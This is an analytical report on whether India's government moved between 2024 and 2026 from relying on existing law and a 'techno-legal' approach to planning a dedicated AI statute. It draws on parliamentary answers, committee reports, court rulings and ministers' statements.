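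On 6 December Rajeev Shukla asked in a starred question whether the government was planning a law to regulate AI and, if not, why not. In his written statement, MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw answered neither yes nor no and did not mention the Digital India Act. He cited India's places in AI rankings, then named hallucination (confident but false output), bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges. He wrote that the government had "accordingly" notified the IT Rules to address these risks. The government notified those rules in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. They can be applied to AI-generated posts but were hardly a response to them.

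Five days later, Vaishnaw answered a follow-up question more directly in the Lok Sabha chamber. He said "we can come up with a new law" if the House agreed and society reached a consensus, and that the government was "open to the idea". The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) reports that he thought a "lot of consensus" was necessary. He was talking mostly about fake narratives and how to hold people accountable for them without damaging free speech. It is therefore uncertain what kind of law he was open to, and a law about false news would not help a patient whose scan had been misread by software.

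On 13 December, Dola Sen asked in the Rajya Sabha about a dedicated AI regulator and about laws on transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. Prasada's reply, MeitY's *Dedicated Regulatory Authority for AI* (2024), covered skills courses, a plan for at least 10,000 graphics processors, doctoral fellowships, a programme for schoolchildren and the locations of 27 planned data laboratories. It also described the eight Responsible AI projects that he would cite throughout 2025. But he did not say whether there would be a regulator, and he did not name any Indian law, existing or planned.

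### What the January 2025 report expected

The subcommittee's report, published less than a month after Prasada's reply to Sen, still covered the Digital India Act. The last of its six recommendations was the sub-group on proposed legislation, which would work with MeitY on the Act, according to CeRAI's summary. Rishikaa and Singh add that the sub-group would help to strengthen the legal framework for digital industries, so that the Act could better address the risks of AI.

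The report that Prasada cited for the techno-legal approach also anticipated legislation. The subcommittee treated the Digital India Act as a proposal still under consideration and wanted experts to prepare for it, though it did not demand an AI law or say what the Act should require of AI companies. Preparing for legislation fits the subcommittee's definition of "techno-legal", in which technology supplements the law. Sridhar noted at the time that several of the recommendations might depart from the "looser" approach commonly associated with India if the government carried them out.

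In March 2025, Prasada gave Parliament the subcommittee report's line about adopting a techno-legal approach. A member who read only that line could easily have concluded that the subcommittee preferred technical tools to a new statute, but it had recommended work on both. IndiaAI's short official summary of the report does not mention the Digital India Act either.

Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, was already less enthusiastic than the subcommittee. In an interview published by the Financial Express the day after the report came out, he called the existing legal framework for AI and intermediaries satisfactory at the moment (Grover, 2025, *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*).

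### Dropped, postponed or replaced?

By the end of 2025 Krishnan sounded more settled in this view. On 16 December he said the government would avoid new AI laws unless "absolutely necessary", arguing that intellectual property law and the DPDP Act already covered a fair number of the issues. According to Rediff's *AI Regulation*, he wanted to concentrate on "enabling pieces of regulation which would allow AI to develop", but added that the government would not stand by if AI caused harm.

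His two examples are weaker than they sound. As the subcommittee reads it, copyright law "covers" the training of commercial models only in that it might make a common practice illegal. The main duties in the DPDP Act had not yet taken effect.

Two days later, the news site Medianama covered the speech and described the Digital India Act as "stalled" in its headline (Singh (2025), in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*). In November, Mint had described it as "still pending".

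These words leave open whether the government had dropped the plan, though some evidence suggests it had. Rishikaa and Singh saw no significant progress after the consultations of March and May 2023, and ministers did not mention the Act in the December 2024 answers where it was most relevant. MeitY had also presented the Act as part of a package with a national data governance policy, and in July 2025 Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government had decided to keep its 2012 data policy instead. But he said so because a member had asked about that policy by name. No minister is on record as abandoning the Digital India Act, and in January 2025 both the subcommittee and Krishnan were still discussing it as a possibility.

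The government postponed the Act, but its reason for doing so changed. In 2023 Chandrasekhar said there was too little time before the election. The new Parliament had five years ahead of it in June 2024, but still no draft appeared. By 2025 Krishnan was saying that existing law was good enough, a reason that could justify waiting indefinitely.

Meanwhile the government was filling some of the gaps with narrower measures. In the law firm JSA's *India chalks out a roadmap for AI, notifies rules for DPDP Act* (2025), partner Probir Roy Chowdhury called this "a deliberate policy choice", with data protection, intellectual property and intermediary rules each covering part of AI. The table compares the 2023 proposals with what India had in place at the end of 2025.

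| MeitY's proposal in 2023 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Define and regulate high-risk AI by statute | No statutory definition |
| Institutional framework for testing | AI Safety Institute, with no general duty to submit a system for testing |
| Periodic risk assessments | Data audits for some organisations under the DPDP Act, not yet in force |
| Rights against automated decisions | Rights to information, correction, erasure and redress under the DPDP Act, not yet in force |
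| Reconsider safe harbour | Safe harbour kept, with draft rules on synthetic media |

The replacement is most convincing for platforms. The rules on synthetic media took effect in February 2026 and were India's first binding duties specific to AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. But they apply only to intermediaries, such as platforms, so they don't cover a company selling software to hospitals or a bank using a model to assess its own loan applicants.

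The government therefore seems to have postponed the Digital India Act as a whole, replaced parts of it, and let the plan to test high-risk AI lapse without announcing a decision. But IAPP reports that when Vaishnaw called for an AI law in June 2026, he argued that the world had changed since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. His ministry had made the same argument for a new statute in Bengaluru.

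## Did the position last through 2026?

MeitY kept to its December position for nearly six months. In June 2026 Vaishnaw said India needed a new law for AI, and in October he promised a consultation paper within a month. By early December the ministry had published neither the paper nor a draft law.

### January to April: no new statute

Vaishnaw was still defending the techno-legal approach on 20 January, when he joined a World Economic Forum panel in Davos titled "AI Power Play, No Referees" (Digital India, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, 2026). He argued that regulation could not consist only of standalone laws, and called for deepfake detectors accurate enough to withstand scrutiny in court (News On AIR, *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach*, 2026). *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister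 says* (Patel, 2026) describes his strategy as pairing robust legislation with Indian-made tools.

A detector reliable enough to satisfy a court is hard to build. A platform can take down a video that is 80% likely to be fake, but that probability is too low for a criminal court to convict the person who made it.

The amended IT Rules, which took effect in February, define synthetic content, require labels on it, and give platforms three hours to remove material after an order from an official or a court. This is the techno-legal approach in its stricter sense, because the law imposes a duty that companies need technical tools to meet. The deadline runs from the order, so a victim who wants to use it must first persuade an official or a judge to act.

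In April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates ministries with support from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, according to IAPP. It appears to be the AI Governance Group from the November 2025 Guidelines under a new name. Neither the group nor the committee has statutory powers, so neither can order a company to test a model.

One remark Vaishnaw made at the AI Impact Summit in February fits the policy less well. He said "we also have to create a new legal framework for cybersecurity" (Deccan Herald, 2026). He was talking about cybersecurity rather than AI in general, but cyber threats later became one of the main arguments for an AI law.

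### The Standing Committee's report

On 30 March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, drawn from both houses of Parliament, presented the results of an inquiry that had begun in January 2025. Nishikant Dubey of the ruling party chaired the committee, and Reddy and Kumar were members. All three had questioned the ministry about AI in 2025. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the committee's report, records evidence from MeitY and many other ministries.

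MeitY told the committee that the IT Act is "technology-neutral", so its provisions apply to AI as they do to any other computer system. It also said India aimed to champion a "pro-innovation" approach. The government maintained that existing laws were sufficient for emerging risks, according to telecomlive's *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*.

Technology neutrality is a limited argument because it only applies the Act's existing rules to AI. A fraudster who uses AI commits the same offence as one who doesn't, but the Act never required anyone to test a diagnostic model before selling it to a hospital.

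The committee asked the Ministry of Home Affairs more directly whether existing laws could cope with AI and, if not, what new ones the government was considering. The ministry replied that the legal framework was "gradually evolving" and listed the IT Act, the new criminal codes and the DPDP Act, which carries fines of up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees. It also said the Digital India Act was "currently under formulation" and would introduce a new central legal framework for AI.

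This is surprising because MeitY's ministers had stopped mentioning the Act. The statement probably dates from mid-2025, since Home Ministry officials testified in June 2025 and some figures in their evidence are from that month. The Home Ministry is not in charge of the Digital India Act and may have been repeating an old plan. But the committee accepted the statement and hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Act. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026) also describes the Act as under formulation.

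The Ministry of Agriculture gave the most concrete example of a legal gap. In explaining why farmers hesitate to use AI, it said that nobody knows who is liable if a system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop fails. The farmer might have a claim against the company that runs the app, the developer of the model or whoever supplied the soil data. Thakur had asked Prasada about this kind of liability in March 2025 but got no answer.

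The committee recommended that the government look into "a comprehensive legislation to prevent the misuse of AI". Its reasons were that several other countries already had binding laws, and that people in India, especially women and children, needed protection from fraud, intimidation and deepfakes. It also wanted the government to consider age restrictions on some platforms.

The recommendation was cautious, and the government does not have to follow it. It also concerned misuse, and a law against misuse would punish someone who clones a voice to empty a bank account but might not help a borrower whom a lender's model has unfairly rejected, because the lender is using the model as intended.

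The report was partly out of date when it appeared, because the committee asked MeitY to speed up draft rules on synthetic media that had taken effect the month before. In August, in a separate report on fake news, the committee welcomed MeitY's draft amendments on deepfakes and urged the government to bring them before Parliament soon, according to The Week (2026). If it meant the February amendments, the government had already done what it asked.

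According to the committee's figures, the government allotted 20.46 crore rupees over five years to "Safe & Trusted AI", the part of the IndiaAI Mission that funds the Responsible AI projects. That is about 0.2% of the mission's 10,371.92 crore. IAPP reports that the number of projects had risen from eight to thirteen by late July 2026. But a ministry that expects technology to handle much of AI regulation would normally spend more on it.

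### June and July: "a requirement for a new law"

Vaishnaw departed from the December position on 11 June, in an interview with the Press Trust of India. He said the government had done certain things under the IT Act, "but I do think there is a requirement for a new law", according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*. His reason was that the world of AI is very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the Act.

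The news site Medianama described Ashwini Vaishnaw's call for a new AI law as a reversal of both the ministry's position and his own 2023 reply to Parliament (article relayed by Azdhan, 2026, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position*). IAPP wrote more cautiously that the interview seemed to contradict the earlier stance, but that the government might include the AI provisions in its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act.

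Cybersecurity is a better explanation for Vaishnaw's change of course in June than the age of the IT Act, which was just as outdated in December. Early in June, the Reserve Bank of India told banks to submit, by 30 June, board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. One of its deputy governors confirmed that the authorities were discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at hacking. IAPP reports both developments but does not connect them to Vaishnaw's interview, so the link is an inference.

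The Reserve Bank's actions also support the December policy to some extent, because the bank published draft guidance on 24 June without waiting for an AI law. The draft covers managing the risks of models, including AI systems that banks buy from other companies. Prasada had said that sector regulators would enforce existing law, and the Reserve Bank was doing so in banking.

Krishnan then said on 3 July that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges from AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). Six days later he announced that the ministry would consult stakeholders and start drafting. This was a clear change from his reluctance in December, but his argument explains the timing better than Vaishnaw's because it is consistent with the old policy having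 been right for a while.

Prasada's answers changed less. On 29 July Manish Tewari, a Lok Sabha member, asked whether generative AI systems and chatbots count as intermediaries and so qualify for safe harbour. Prasada replied that it depends on the nature of the service, what the AI system does, and which provisions of the IT Act and IT Rules apply. He added that the Act is technology-neutral.

That may be correct, but it does not settle the hard case of a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person. If the chatbot's provider is an intermediary, it can argue that safe harbour protects it, although the subcommittee had thought that AI providers could not rely on this by default. The duties on synthetic media also apply only to intermediaries, so a provider outside that category may lose safe harbour but escape the labelling duty. Prasada did not say which services count as intermediaries,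 and the courts will probably have to decide.

The courts were already ruling on some of these questions. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It provisionally found that the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. The subcommittee had read the Act's exceptions much more narrowly. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister, and his family to impropriety over an ethanol programme. The judges asked why people had to go to court to get clearly abusive material taken down. IAPP describes both cases.

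The copyright ruling supports relying on existing law, because a judge could apply an old exception to a new technology without new legislation. The Gadkari case is less encouraging, because most victims of deepfakes, unlike a cabinet minister, can't afford to sue.

### October: a promise and a threshold

On 8 October Vaishnaw said at the launch of a World Bank report on AI that the government would publish a consultation paper within 30 days. He made a case for regulation, which Business Today reported under the headline *‘Time has come’* (2026). He called safety the most important subject and spoke at length about deepfakes, which he said lead people into "doing wrong things and believing wrong things" (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). He also expected industry to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks.

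Vaishnaw's language about law had hardly changed. "We have always maintained that AI cannot be regulated by just having a law", he said, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). He called for a "techno-legal solution", and Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework. His reported remarks mentioned "regulations", which could equally mean rules under the IT Act or a new statute.

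On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, he was more definite, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold at which the government should come up with a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). At the same event a year earlier, he had said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" (NDTV, 2025).

He did not say which risks had crossed the threshold, or when. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) lists the sectors he described as adopting AI rapidly, including banking, insurance and manufacturing, but notes that he set out no obligations for them. He wanted human oversight across AI systems, and he wanted the countries with the strongest AI industries to share principles for evaluating the technology. By then the paper was due "in the coming weeks", with no date.

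### The delay

The 30-day period ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the consultation paper was late and that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper described global concerns over AI and encryption as context for the delay.

The explanation is plausible. Officials who want to propose tests for the most capable models have to decide what to test for, and the answer may have changed while they were writing. A more ordinary explanation is that they may have had to write much of the paper in a month, since Vaishnaw said on 8 October "I will request the department" to produce it.

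In March 2025, Prasada cited the pace of change to explain the techno-legal approach. In July 2026, Krishnan cited evolving risks to explain why India might need a law. The ministry then cited new models to explain why it could not yet consult the public about one. Companies will keep releasing better models, so the ministry could postpone the consultation paper repeatedly for the same reason.

### A reversal, or an option kept open?

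The main reason to call this a reversal is what officials said about existing law. In December, Prasada relied on current statutes and sector regulators, and Krishnan thought the laws already covered many of the issues. By July, Krishnan was preparing to draft legislation. The law barely changed in between, apart from the rules on synthetic media, and the DPDP Act will not take full effect until 13 May 2027. So the ministry changed its judgement of whether existing laws would be enough before it had tried them in full.

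The other reading is that the government used an option it had deliberately kept. Prasada's December answer ruled out a horizontal law only "at this stage". In September 2025, Vaishnaw had already said that the parts of the policy needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, while the rest would remain a framework, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). He said this had been the approach all along. His October 2026 speeches, on safety and a threshold of risk, are close to what he had described.

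Vaishnaw's continued use of "techno-legal" is much weaker evidence that the position lasted. The subcommittee had defined the term as law supplemented by technology, and that law could be the existing statutes, a new one or both. He could therefore keep using the term whatever he decided about legislation.

The reading that the government was keeping the option of a law open fits Vaishnaw and the text of Prasada's answer. It fits Krishnan less well, because he had argued for restraint on principle and not only for the time being. It would also be more convincing if anyone at MeitY had said in 2025 what would end the "stage", such as a serious incident or a failed prosecution, since a government that keeps an option open normally has some idea of when it would use it. Vaishnaw had not defined the threshold that he announced AI had crossed.

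On balance, the ministry reversed its judgement that existing law was enough. This did not contradict its written answer, which was qualified by the words "at this stage". The ministry may not have dropped its objection to a horizontal law, since Vaishnaw called for "a law" in October but did not say that it would cover every sector. The government could still maintain that India does not need a single AI statute if the consultation paper proposes amendments to the IT Act or narrow rules for the most capable models.
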